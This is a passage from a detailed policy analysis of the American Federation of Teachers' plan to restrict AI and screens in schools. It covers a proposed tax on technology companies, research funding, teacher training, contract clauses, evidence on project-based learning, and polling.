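| Nvidia | 120 | 1.2 | 216 | 2.2 |
| Total | 492 | 4.9 | 1,819 | 18.2 |

American public schools spend roughly $900 billion a year on about 49 million pupils. If all the levy money went to schools, the levy on profits would cover about one day of a 180-day school year, or $100 per pupil. The levy on revenue would cover between three and four days, or about $370 per pupil. The union's resolution lists eight uses for the money, and if schools got an equal eighth of the revenue levy, they would receive about $46 per pupil.

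How much each company would owe also depends on whether the tax is on revenue or profit. Amazon would owe about 40 percent of the revenue levy but only 16 percent of the profit levy, because it sells many ordinary goods at thin margins. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, would owe 12 percent of the revenue levy and 24 percent of the profit levy. The revenue levy would therefore be a rather poor way to capture gains from AI, since its largest bill would go to an online store.

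A federal tax would probably cover only American business, but this hardly changes the result for a tax on profits. ITEP's estimates of tax breaks and effective rates together imply that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made a little over $400 billion in American profit before tax. One percent of that is $4.1 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the same four companies in the table. The difference would be much larger for a tax on revenue, because these companies make a large share of their sales abroad.

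ITEP estimates that existing tax breaks were worth $75 billion to the five companies in 2025, about 15 times what a 1 percent levy on profits would raise, although the companies will pay some of that tax later. The convention also passed AFT's *Fighting for Tax Justice for American Workers by Addressing the Tax Gap* (2026), which calls for stricter enforcement against people and companies that don't pay what they owe. Stricter enforcement would not affect these tax breaks, because they are legal.

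### How many jobs AI has cost

The union justifies the tax partly on the grounds that AI displaces workers, though the number displaced so far is small. Companies cited AI as a factor in 54,694 job losses in 2025 (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act*, 2026). American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the 2025 total is about the number who lose their jobs this way in one day.

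The count could be too high or too low. A company with falling sales may attribute its layoffs to AI because that sounds better to investors. The count also omits jobs that disappear when a company stops hiring junior staff because AI does their work, since nobody is laid off. Foushee and Casar proposed a federal study in June because Congress lacks reliable data, and they proposed the tax two months later.

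Casar would tie the tax rate to unemployment. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little unless AI replaces millions of workers, as Silicon Valley predicts, in which case the country will need the money. That is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but unemployment is a crude trigger because it also rises in ordinary recessions. The tax would then go up for reasons unrelated to AI, just as the companies' customers were cutting back. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax only in an extraordinary national emergency.

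The union also points out in its resolution that taxpayers funded much of the research behind AI and that public schools educated the people who built it. This argument for the tax doesn't depend on job losses. Ramzanali likewise thinks AI has almost certainly cost the public more than it has generated in tax revenue. But if the complaint is that rich companies pay too little, the natural remedy is to raise their ordinary taxes. A special tax on AI makes more sense if AI does a particular kind of damage, but the evidence of such damage is still thin.

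### Who would end up paying

Companies can pass a tax on to their customers. After Britain began taxing large technology companies' digital revenue at 2 percent in 2020, Google added 2 percent to advertisers' bills there. Schools are customers too, though the effect on them would be slight. The Khan Academy program in the Tennessee trial cost about $15 per pupil. Even if all of that went to AI, a 3 percent tax passed on in full would add 45 cents per pupil, or $4,500 in a district of 10,000. Casar's bill also excludes some nonprofit uses. The tax rate would go up if unemployment rose, so schools would pay more just as their state funding came under pressure.

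Many economists object more broadly that taxing something businesses use in production does more damage than taxing their profits. A token tax would fall equally on a company that replaces its clerks with AI and on a hospital that uses AI to catch errors its doctors miss. It would also fall on teachers who use AI to plan lessons, which the union trains them to do. Casar replied that revenue from a token tax would grow as AI spread, whereas corporate profits may have little to do with AI. He is right that a token tax is more closely linked to AI, but it would still tax harmful and helpful uses alike.

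Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a tax on AI to do "far less than its supporters hope". They would raise taxes on income from capital across the whole economy, Leddy reports. Researchers at the Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower and simpler business taxes, would also rather tax the profits from AI than single out data centers. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, the foundation's president, Bunn, and his colleague Muresiano (2026) object to adding an "apocalypse clause" to the tax code.

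But profits are easier to move than sales or electricity. A company can assign a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its American business pay to use it, which turns American profit into foreign profit. ITEP wants Congress to end this practice as part of any reform. A tax on AI sold to American customers is harder to dodge, and Casar's bill counts some deals between affiliates so that a company can't sell AI cheaply to itself. The bill is weaker on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs one would owe the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs, but it could deny that this was its reason.

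Tax Foundation researchers warn that the Wyden and Warner proposals might drive data center investment overseas because they would not cover facilities built abroad. Scott Lincicome of Cato also worries about blocking data centers, but he would end their current subsidies because he expects companies to build without them. Wyden's position on subsidies is similar.

The risk of trade retaliation is a weaker objection to an American tax on American companies than to a foreign one. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies, and Canada dropped its digital tax in 2025 under that pressure. Other governments would have little reason to retaliate against the United States for taxing Google. They might well copy the tax, though, and American negotiators would find it harder to call a French or British digital tax unfair.

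None of the federal bills has become law. PRIA lists three cosponsors for Casar's bill, all Democrats, and no votes. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Voters seem more supportive. Ramzanali cites a Project 270 poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. A state that wanted the money for its schools could follow Maryland without waiting for Congress, but it would probably have to defend the tax in court for years.

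## Independent research, teacher training and hands-on learning

Evidence on how screens and AI affect young children is scarce, so the union proposes a research consortium in point 8. Point 6 covers what teachers should know and decide, and point 3 covers what pupils should do once they put the devices away. In point 9, the union asks for money to pay for these measures but doesn't estimate how much they would cost.

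### A research body without industry money

Weingarten argued that it makes no sense for 50 states and 13,000 districts to each work out how best to teach reading or how much screen time suits a six-year-old. The consortium would study teaching in general, but she would make screens, technology and AI its top priorities.

England already has something similar in the Education Endowment Foundation, which began in 2011 with £125 million from the government and pays outside evaluators to run trials in schools. So the idea is practical, at least where a government is willing to pay for it.

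The rule against companies paying for research on their own products would exclude Google's trial in Sierra Leone, even though it used outside testers. Companies could still cooperate with researchers, who need their data. For example, only the company's chat records could show how rarely pupils in Tennessee asked Khanmigo for help.

The rule is less clear about foundations. Much education philanthropy comes from technology fortunes. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose wealth comes from Meta, helps pay for *Education Week*'s coverage of education technology, though the newspaper keeps editorial control. The union hasn't said whether the initiative's money would be acceptable for a study of tablets. A sensible test would be whether the donor still owns a large stake in a company that the study could help or hurt.

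### What happened to the $289 million

Jones and Beam asked who would pay for the research "once both federal money and tech money are off the table". Weingarten accused the Trump administration of withholding $289 million, which Jones and Beam rounded to $300 million.

The number was an estimate of what might go unspent. It comes from *FY 2025 Appropriations Act IES Funding* (2026), a memo by Knowledge Alliance, which represents 20 private research organizations, some of them federal contractors. The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the Education Department's research arm, had until September 30, 2026, to spend its 2025 money, but the White House budget office had not released much of it.

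Most of that money eventually went out. *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026) reports that the budget office released about $224 million in May, after holding it for more than a year. *Ed. Dept. Risks Letting $180 Million for Research Expire as Deadline Looms* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that the institute had spent $587 million of its $768 million by August 26. It spent the remaining $170 million or so by the deadline, according to *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (Lieberman, 2026). Weingarten was right about the holdup in spring, but her figure is now out of date.

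The 2026 funding is a bigger worry. Congress provided $790 million and rejected a proposed 67 percent cut, according to *FY26 Offers Hope for IES and the Science of Reading Hearing* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies. In early September, the budget office was still withholding $465 million of it. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but a larger appropriation won't help much if the White House doesn't release it.

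The institute also has few people to award money. It lost 170 of its 192 staff between January 2025 and January 2026, and the department ended 108 of its contracts, according to GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 1 report from Congress's watchdog agency. The institute has since hired at least nine people, most of whom it had laid off. GAO found that the institute still has no strategic plan.

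One casualty directly relevant to point 1 is a new national dataset that researchers have been waiting for, which follows children from kindergarten to third grade. The last one began in the 2010-11 school year, before most kindergartners had a school tablet.

The institute plans to award about $250 million in grants for fiscal 2027. The topics it has announced include literacy and science but not AI or screens, although a trial of an AI reading tutor could probably qualify under literacy. Other federal money looks no more dependable. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that the National Science Foundation was more than a billion dollars behind on its grants in September. The AFT and AAUP, a professors' association, also accused the White House in a joint statement of shifting university research money to AI and private companies. Sparks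 (2026) writes in *The Future of Education Research* that states may have to take over much of the work. That would create the duplication Weingarten wanted to avoid.

### A trial for grades three to five

Suppose 50 elementary schools volunteer, each with two classes per grade in grades three, four and five. In each grade, a coin toss decides which class uses a mathematics practice program with an AI tutor. The other class uses the same program with prewritten hints instead of the tutor. Both classes practice for 20 minutes, three days a week. This is the right comparison for point 2 because the plan would let these pupils keep their laptops.

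The main outcome would be scores on two paper mathematics tests taken without AI, one in May and one in the fall to see whether any difference lasts. Researchers could also time how long each child keeps trying to solve a hard puzzle, since persistence is one of the union's reasons for the ban. The trial would include about 7,000 pupils and, on ordinary assumptions about how much classes differ, could detect an effect of roughly 0.08 standard deviations. It could therefore rule out a large benefit or harm but might miss a small one.

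Such a trial would probably cost several million dollars. Companies have little reason to pay for one, because it could show that the AI in their product adds nothing. Parents would also have to consent, and some AI products don't accept children under 13.

Timing may be the worst obstacle. A federal grant competition usually takes six to ten months, according to The Hechinger Report. If the institute opens its main competition in December 2026 as planned, researchers might have money by fall 2027, recruit schools for 2028-29 and finish testing in fall 2029. By then the company would have replaced the tutor several times. A consortium with its own money could start sooner and test features that outlast any one version, such as waiting for a child to ask for help.

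### How many teachers use AI, and how many have had training

Gallup found that 59 percent of educators used AI tools last year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Of those users, 64 percent, or 38 percent of all educators, said the tools freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them.

Other surveys give quite different numbers. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that 85 percent of teachers used AI in 2024-25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The gap probably reflects how each survey defined use more than any real decline. In 2023-24, only a quarter of English, mathematics and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching, according to eSchool News (2025), so use has grown since then. It may now have leveled off. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and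 What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported that use held steady over the past year.

Teachers seem to use AI mostly for preparation and paperwork. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) found that teachers in one district used it more often to plan lessons, adapt them to different pupils and write to parents than to grade work and give feedback.

Training has spread more slowly than use:

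| Survey of teachers | No AI training | Several sessions | Ongoing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Almost 60% | – | – |
| Fall 2025 | 50% | 14% | 5% |
| February-March 2026 | 42% | 22% | 9% |

These figures come from *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026). About 27 percent of the 651 teachers in the latest survey had presumably attended a single session. By November, most educators had received some training (Langreo, 2026, *Teachers Pinpoint What’s Missing in Professional Development About AI*), and most programs that prepare new teachers offered some too (Klein, 2026, *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education*).

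In the winter survey, 37 percent of teachers were only slightly eager, or not at all eager, to learn about using AI in their teaching. Shen (2026) reported in *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* that teachers at one of the Academy's workshops in May saw promise in AI for planning lessons but worried about its effect on pupils' thinking.

Point 6 would also let trained teachers decide how to use technology in their own classrooms, which conflicts with the first two points. For example, point 2 would prevent a third-grade teacher who has taken the Academy's courses from trying a reading tutor.

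### How AI gets into a union contract

American school districts generally have to bargain with a teachers' union over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over matters that the law leaves to management. Districts have long treated technology as a management matter. Rob Weil, who directs field programs in the AFT's educational issues department, thinks that may be reasonable for laptops, but he argues that AI changes how teachers do their jobs, so districts must bargain over it.

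In St. Paul, the district required teachers to enter spelling test results into an AI tool, which sorted the children into groups and suggested lessons. One teacher complained, "Well, that's my job." The union local's president, Leah VanDassor, asked Weil for help, and he sent many pages of suggested language. The union and the district reached a tentative deal in August 2025 on two-year contracts for about 4,000 staff, according to The Union Advocate's *St. Paul educators reach tentative deal, shift focus to levy campaign* (2025).

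The union first proposed that the district could not use AI to cut anyone's position, hours or pay. According to AFT, it settled for a promise not to lay off members as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting AI. If the district buys an AI reading tutor in September and a reading specialist retires in June, it can leave her job empty without breaking the contract. If it instead laid her off two years later and blamed the budget, the union would have trouble proving that the AI tutor was the cause. VanDassor admits the clause is "not great" and hopes to improve it next time.

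The local did better on discipline. The district can't discipline teachers, transfer them against their will or decline to renew their contracts "based solely" on AI data. Because of the word "solely," a principal could still act on an AI score combined with one brief classroom visit. Teachers also won a role in choosing and assessing new tools, which is close to the demand in point 6.

Other contracts vary a lot:

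| District | What the agreement does on AI |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 2025 | Creates a joint committee to study generative AI |
| St. Paul, 2025 | Limits layoffs and discipline; involves teachers in choosing tools |
| San Francisco, 2026 | Includes terms on the use of AI |
| Detroit, 2026 | Bars AI from grading, discipline and special education decisions; requires training and a public list of approved tools |

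The details for Philadelphia come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), those for San Francisco from the school district, SFUSD (2026), and those for Detroit from BridgeDetroit. Detroit's clause does the most for pupils because it gives them a right to a human decision about their grades. None of the four, as described, keeps AI away from elementary pupils.

Weingarten's prediction that AI will come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" is plausible but hard to check without a national count. It is also a modest prediction, since a union can raise AI and win only a committee to study it.

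### Independent research but sponsored training

The union won't accept AI companies' money for research on their products, but it accepts $23 million from them to train teachers. The usual defense is that a sponsor can distort a study without readers knowing, by choosing the comparison group or hiding a bad result, whereas teachers attend the training themselves and can complain if it turns into a sales pitch.

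That is only partly convincing, because a teacher who can spot a sales pitch still can't tell from a workshop whether the planning tool she learned to use will help her pupils. In the Turkish trial of a chatbot for teachers, pupils' motivation fell even though their teachers used it willingly.

The union seems to see the problem, since its plan, according to Sparks, also calls for the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers. Until that training exists, the Academy meets a real need, but Weil is its chief executive and also advises locals on AI clauses. A local bargaining to keep AI out of a job would be taking advice from the head of an organization that AI companies fund. Nothing in the St. Paul clauses suggests he was lenient toward the industry, but the AFT could remove the doubt by giving the two jobs to different people.

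The consortium could also study the Academy's training without funding from Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. It could offer the training to a random selection of the teachers who apply, delay it for the rest, and compare how much the two groups' pupils learn.

### Do projects teach more?

Weingarten wants active learning to be the norm in every grade. She said "it works" but cited no trial. Some good trials exist, and their results are more encouraging than those of most research on classroom software.

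Duke, Halvorsen and colleagues (2021), in *Putting PjBL to the Test*, randomly assigned second-grade teachers in low-income Michigan schools to teach social studies through projects. In one project, pupils proposed improvements to a local park, much like Weingarten's example of pupils presenting an idea to town officials. Pupils taught this way scored 0.48 standard deviations higher in social studies and 0.18 higher in reading informational text, but showed no clear gain in writing or motivation. Krajcik, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested science projects with third graders in 46 Michigan schools and found a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. Saavedra and colleagues (2021) found that projects in high school Advanced Placement courses raised the share of students who passed the exam by about eight percentage points.

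In a less successful English trial, Menzies and colleagues (2016) found that projects had no clear effect on the literacy of 11- and 12-year-olds and may have hurt poorer pupils. Many schools dropped out, which makes the result uncertain but also suggests that the method is hard to keep up.

The three American trials all received funding from the George Lucas Educational Foundation, which promotes project-based learning. The foundation doesn't sell the lessons, so the union's rule would allow the funding, but a funder can want a particular result even with nothing to sell. The trials show that good projects can work better than ordinary lessons. They don't show how much a class gains by giving up its tablets, because none of them compared projects with screens.

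The main objection comes from cognitive psychology. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argued that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A fourth grader planning a garden bed has to think about the boards, the tape measure and her partner's opinions. If she doesn't already understand fractions, she has little attention left to learn them. Klahr and Nigam (2004) tested third and fourth graders on designing a fair experiment with balls and ramps. Of those taught directly, 77 percent mastered it, compared with 23 percent of those who explored on their own.

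But teachers can guide children through a project. Alfieri and colleagues (2011) pooled many studies and found that unassisted discovery did 0.38 standard deviations worse than explicit teaching, while guided discovery did 0.30 better than other methods. The Michigan second-grade teachers followed detailed lesson plans that included direct teaching of reading and writing. The dispute is therefore mostly about when to teach explicitly and how much guidance to give, and a teacher can sensibly explain fractions before starting the garden project.

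If schools took "the norm" literally, it would do the most damage in early reading. Children generally need someone to teach them which letters make which sounds. The AFT's own July convention unanimously backed reading support that includes phonics, Sparks reported, and one local president complained that districts had for years told teachers to use harmful methods. Those methods had also sounded more natural than drills.

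Weingarten pointed out that, among older students, more than 90 percent of those who concentrate in career and technical courses graduate. Many students who drop out leave before they can complete enough courses to count as concentrators, so this figure overstates the programs' effect. A long-running randomized trial of career academies, which are small programs within high schools, gives better evidence. Kemple (2008) found that the academies did not change graduation rates but raised earnings by about 11 percent over the eight years after high school.

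### What would happen to state tests

Federal law requires states to test reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school, and to use the results to identify struggling schools. A teacher whose school will be judged on tests in April may reasonably choose practice questions over a hands-on project such as a garden. This is why Weingarten wants to change accountability along with teaching.

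The law already lets states deliver part of a test through portfolios or projects, but replacing the annual tests altogether would take an act of Congress or a federal waiver. Her model is the New York Performance Standards Consortium, a group of public high schools where, instead of taking most of the state's graduation exams, students complete long papers and projects and defend them before a panel. The defense is more useful now that chatbots can write papers, because a student who had one write her paper will struggle to answer questions about it.

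Such work is harder to use for comparing schools. Vermont tried portfolios for fourth and eighth graders in the early 1990s, and RAND found that two teachers scoring the same portfolio often disagreed. The correlation between their scores was about 0.4 in the first year, though it later improved in mathematics. Scoring also takes time. Two teachers who each spent 30 minutes on every portfolio in a class of 24 would need 24 hours in total.

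A state could keep a short common test to compare schools and use projects to judge individual students. The union hasn't said whether it would accept that, or what share of a school's rating should come from each.

### The bill for the schools

Point 9 asks states and the federal government to reverse a decline in funding since the Great Recession and to direct money to the pupils who need it most. Weingarten's main evidence is that 42 states spend a smaller share of their economies on public schools than in 2006. That share is a fair measure of effort, but its decline doesn't mean that schools have less money. Spending per pupil has risen nationally, even after inflation. The share fell because the economy grew faster than school budgets.

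She also wants to stop vouchers from taking money out of public schools. She said Florida's program diverts $5 billion a year, and that the new federal tax credit for private school scholarships could cost more than $50 billion, double what the federal government spends on poor children and those with disabilities. The two main federal programs for those children total about $34 billion, so $50 billion would be about one and a half times as much. A former Education Department official expects the credit to generate only $3 billion for scholarships in 2027, according to Education Week.

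Her claim that money improves results has good support. Jackson and Mackevicius (2024) pooled studies of school spending and found that an extra $1,000 per pupil each year for four years raised test scores by about 0.03 standard deviations and college attendance by 2.8 percentage points. Spending that much on all 49 million public school pupils would cost $49 billion a year.

The union has not estimated the cost of its own list, which includes higher pay, smaller classes and many more community schools. Cutting the typical class from 24 pupils to 22 would require about 9 percent more teachers, or roughly 290,000 people. At $100,000 each in pay and benefits, these teachers alone would cost $29 billion a year, well above the $18 billion that a 1 percent tax on the five largest technology companies' revenue would raise.

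Giving up devices would save little by comparison. If each of the roughly 10 million pupils in kindergarten through second grade has a $300 tablet that lasts four years, schools would save about $750 million a year, enough to pay for 7,500 of the 290,000 teachers.

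## Who supported the plan and who opposed it

Weingarten's speech won over some people who oppose the union on almost everything else, but some critics on the left still thought the union was too friendly with AI companies. Many groups had taken their positions before the speech or stated them in September, when New York City and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI. Their views concern the plan's main demands, but only some groups were responding to Weingarten.

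### Parents and child-safety campaigners

Parents campaigned against classroom screens before the union did. In Los Angeles, parents and teachers founded Schools Beyond Screens and, according to Jones and Beam, pressed the school board for more than a year before it voted for limits. Fortune (2026) reported that many parents around the country had first lobbied for phone bans and then objected to the devices schools hand out, complaining that a school laptop undermines the limits they set at home. NBC News Clone's *Teachers union president calls for limits on AI and screen time*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report, describes Weingarten as a prominent new ally of these parents.

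Child-safety campaigners had asked for more than Weingarten did. In April, 120 organizations and 142 experts called for a five-year pause on generative AI for all pupils through 12th grade, according to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026). The signers included Jared Cooney Horvath, whose work Weingarten cited, and Emily Cherkin, who had attacked the union's ties to AI companies. Unlike the AFT, they listed conditions a product must meet before schools use it, including improving learning without causing cognitive offloading, showing "absolute safety" and not being used for cheating. No product could meet all of these conditions, because pupils can use even a library book to cheat, so the pause could easily become permanent.

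The campaigners also overstated the evidence. In Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), they wrote that students who study with chatbots do worse on tests even when the chatbot withholds answers. But in the Turkish experiment with high school students, withholding answers largely prevented the drop in scores.

Not all parents' groups want bans. The National Parents Union, an advocacy group rather than a labor union, wants legal safeguards on chatbots but also wants schools to teach AI as a core skill. One slide in its *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026) reads "A ban is not a plan." In September its president, Keri Rodrigues, called New York's new restrictions "a political mess" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Kelly Clancy, who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces,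 thought the same policy was too weak, partly because it lets some high school students try AI. The AFT's plan would also let them use it, so she would presumably object to that plan too.

### Technology groups and school administrators

Sparks and Chalkbeat quoted no technology company in their reports on the speech. Associations and nonprofits that work with schools made most of the public arguments for keeping the technology. In the January letter, which the AFT had endorsed, groups of administrators, librarians and technology staff warned that pulling back would leave students "less prepared for both today's and tomorrow's demands."

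Richard Culatta, head of the educator-training organization ISTE+ASCD, made a similar argument in April. In *Welcome to the ‘Funky’ Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (Klein, 2026), he said that schools had explained their use of technology badly to parents, but that too many restrictions would give children an 18th-century education. This is a weak objection to point 1, because a child who first uses a school laptop in third grade still has ten years of school left. It is a better objection to a pause through 12th grade. Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise objected on equity grounds.

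Administrators had more practical concerns. Scott Hill, a Republican state senator in Kansas, introduced a bill that would have banned technology in elementary schools with limited exceptions. Several districts replied that they needed the technology for state tests and for managing classrooms. Gillian Chapman, superintendent of the Blue Valley district, said that the bill overrode local control and that schools were being blamed for problems caused by social media. The AFT's screen ban would interfere less with state testing, which starts in third grade.

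Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools who now directs an education program at the Aspen Institute, worried about pupils with special needs and those learning English. In Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), she said technology had real benefits for them that schools should not give up. She would not yet call the new district bans good or bad.

### Why party lines do not hold

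Matt Lamb, a conservative writer, agreed with Weingarten about screens. In *Everyone Agrees*, an article for AMAC, a conservative group for older Americans, Lamb (2026) attacked her over pandemic school closures and the union's positions on gender but credited her with "a brief moment of lucidity." He did not discuss the tech tax or the ban on AI in elementary schools, so his agreement may not extend to the rest of the plan.

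People on the left and right support similar policies for different reasons. Zohran Mamdani, New York's democratic socialist mayor, defended his city's restrictions by saying AI companies exist to make a profit. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued at a January hearing that devices in school had contributed to a mental health crisis among teenagers and lowered their achievement.

Lawmakers in both parties often rely on the same evidence. Horvath's book persuaded Hill, who calls himself "very conservative," and Angela Arsenault, a Democratic state representative in Vermont, cited Horvath's work in support of her bill. Their agreement is not independent confirmation that screens lower test scores, because they may have got the idea from the same neuroscientist.

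State affiliates of the National Education Association (NEA) took different sides on these bills. Vermont's affiliate opposed Arsenault's bill, which would let parents opt their children out of classroom technology. Its president said teachers would have to create digital and paper versions of every assignment. Iowa's affiliate supported a limit of 60 minutes a day on digital instruction in elementary schools, although the sponsor was a Republican and a founding member of a local chapter of Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group. The Kansas affiliate and the state's PTA both opposed Hill's bill.

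Teachers' workload may explain some of this better than party does. A teacher can still give the whole class the same lesson under a daily limit, but an opt-out can mean preparing two lessons. Hill's bill included both a ban and an opt-out from one-to-one programs.

The plan's critics on the left mostly objected to the union's relationship with the companies. Big Education Ape's *Randi Weingarten vs. the Algorithm* (2026), a blog post from the day after the speech, summarizes their complaint as letting the fox into the henhouse, but names no one who made it. The Washington Teachers' Union resolution is firmer evidence that some of the AFT's own members felt this way. Other liberals were friendlier to the plan, including the Century Foundation (2026), a think tank that cited it as a sign of growing pressure to slow the spread of AI in schools.

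### The federal government's mixed position

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order promoting AI in schools. The order calls for teacher training and "early exposure to AI concepts," and it directs the Education Department to favor AI when awarding some grants. More than 60 companies later pledged to supply schools with AI tools and materials. In March 2026, Melania Trump appeared at the White House with a humanoid robot and described a robot teacher called Plato, which does not exist yet but would be "always patient, always available."

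Two months later, one week before Weingarten's speech, the Surgeon General's office advised schools to limit screen time. It urged them to buy more printed textbooks, favor pen-and-paper lessons, ban phones and make more time for physical and social activities in every grade.

Kirsten Baesler, the assistant secretary of education for elementary and secondary schools, has since taken a position between the two. Klein reported in September that Baesler had urged schools to consider the "educational value" of technology as well as the minutes pupils spend on it. Her department gave the same advice in a recent letter.

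These positions lead to different views of a first grader reading aloud to an AI tutor for 20 minutes a day. Under the Surgeon General's advice, a school should probably try to cut those 20 minutes. Baesler would ask whether the tutor improves the child's reading. Trump's order favors introducing children to AI early, though a teacher could do that without an AI tutor. Both of the AFT's bans would prohibit the tutor, even if it improved the child's reading.

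None of this federal advice stops a district from adopting the union's limits. The executive order could put such a district at a disadvantage for grants that favor AI, but the district could still propose a project for high school students or teachers.

The White House said little about classroom screens in its response to the speech. It pointed to Trump's orders on AI and said that federal spending on the Education Department had not raised achievement. A spokesman, Davis Ingle, called Weingarten "the last person who should be weighing in" on what is best for students, because the AFT had pushed for safety measures before schools reopened during the pandemic. Weingarten had been harsh too, suggesting that the administration took a hands-off approach because technology executives were paying for Trump's ballroom, presidential library and political committees. She presented this as a suspicion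 and did not prove it.

### AFT members and other unions

Two AFT members whom Sparks quoted on the day of the speech were wary of AI but did not want to avoid it altogether. Leah VanDassor, president of the St. Paul local, said it would be "awesome" if AI made her job easier, as long as people still made the important decisions. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York City high school, tells her students that they will never develop critical thinking if they rely on AI for it. She agreed with Weingarten that teachers need to work with the companies and show students how to use AI. Neither was quoted on the elementary ban, which would not affect Rosenberg's classes.

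The National Education Association (NEA) adopted its main policy statement on AI in July 2024. *NEA delegates approve measure to recommend policy actions* (2024) describes the statement as putting the relationship between students and educators at the center of teaching and opposing the use of AI as the only or main basis for grades, discipline and other important decisions. A report released with the statement calls for all students to learn about AI across the curriculum, including its biases and environmental effects. The union's description mentions no minimum age in either document.

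The Massachusetts Teachers Association, an NEA affiliate that represents 117,000 educators, has gone much further. It wants to keep AI out of public education "until we fully understand its risks and dangers," and its immediate demand is a moratorium on student-facing generative AI through 12th grade. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* calls "AI literacy" a Trojan horse for privatizing schools, although the NEA wants every student to have it.

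| Group | Elementary pupils | High school students | When the limits would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFT | No student-facing AI | AI with an educator supervising | No date or condition |
| Massachusetts Teachers Association | No student-facing generative AI | The same | When people fully understand the risks |
| Fairplay's coalition | No student-facing generative AI | The same | After five years, for products that meet its conditions |
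| NEA, 2024 | Lessons about AI; no stated ban | The same | – |
| National Parents Union | AI lessons with safeguards | The same | – |

The toolkit gives local unions draft letters, contract clauses and resolutions for school boards. It also includes a plan from the Somerville Educators' Union, a local near Boston, to seek an immediate pause on generative AI until the district agrees on contract language and student policies. That condition has more to do with bargaining than with research, because the district could meet it by signing a good contract before anyone knows whether AI harms young children.

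### What the polls asked

The main polls from 2026 measured opinion on AI for children of all ages or on screens in general, not on a ban limited to elementary school.

Several polls asked parents or the wider public about schools' use of technology. The National Parents Union (2026) began its poll of public school parents the day after Weingarten's speech. The Century Foundation had surveyed voters a few days earlier. *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) gives early results from the conservative institute's July poll of parents. Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* (2026) also asked voters about particular uses of AI, while YouGov asked adults about children using AI at all. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) has the most detailed results for teachers.

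| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Parents Union | 1,527 parents, May 28–June 1 | Does your child's school use computers or tablets too much, the right amount or not enough? | 17% too much; 74% about right; 6% not enough |
| National Parents Union | Same parents | How important is it that the school focuses on "teaching students how to use AI effectively"? | 63% important; 21% not too important; 12% should not do it |
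| Institute for Family Studies | 2,000 parents, July | Support or oppose "such a policy to pause the introduction of AI into schools"? | 75% support; 25% oppose |
| The Century Foundation | 2,002 registered voters, May 21–24 | Keep classroom technology and AI to a minimum, embrace what is proven under government rules, or let schools decide? | 49% minimum; 28% embrace with rules; 23% schools decide |
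| Change Research | 2,006 registered voters, July 13–17 | Support or oppose different uses of AI by students? | 63% support help in understanding a topic; 12% support having AI write assignments or produce answers |
| YouGov | About 1,100 adults, spring | Is it a good or bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools? | 55% bad, 16% good; among parents, 42% bad, 30% good |
| Ipsos | 545 teachers, April 27–May 5 | Does AI have a positive or negative impact on K-12 education? | 9% positive; 49% mixed; 40% negative |

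The finding that 75 percent support a pause, the result most favorable to a ban, needs some caution. The words "such a policy" refer to a description that the institute left out of its preview and that could have swayed people. The answers also add up to 100 percent, so parents apparently could not say they were unsure. In the same month the National School Choice Awareness Foundation surveyed 2,053 parents and published the results as *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It’s Used Matters* (2026).

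Both results could be right, because a parent may want schools to pause AI use until they have rules and still like the idea of a chatbot that explains fractions. The Change Research poll suggests that people's views depend heavily on what the AI does. They mostly approve of using it to explain material but overwhelmingly reject having it write students' work for them, which is close to the distinction researchers draw when they study offloading.

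The Century Foundation adds the first two groups together to emphasize that 77 percent of voters want government rules. The last two groups combined make up the 51 percent who did not choose to keep technology to a minimum. Republicans were the most likely to choose the minimum, at 54 percent, compared with 47 percent of Democrats. But in the YouGov poll, Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to say that letting children use AI is a good idea, so they are not consistently the stricter party.

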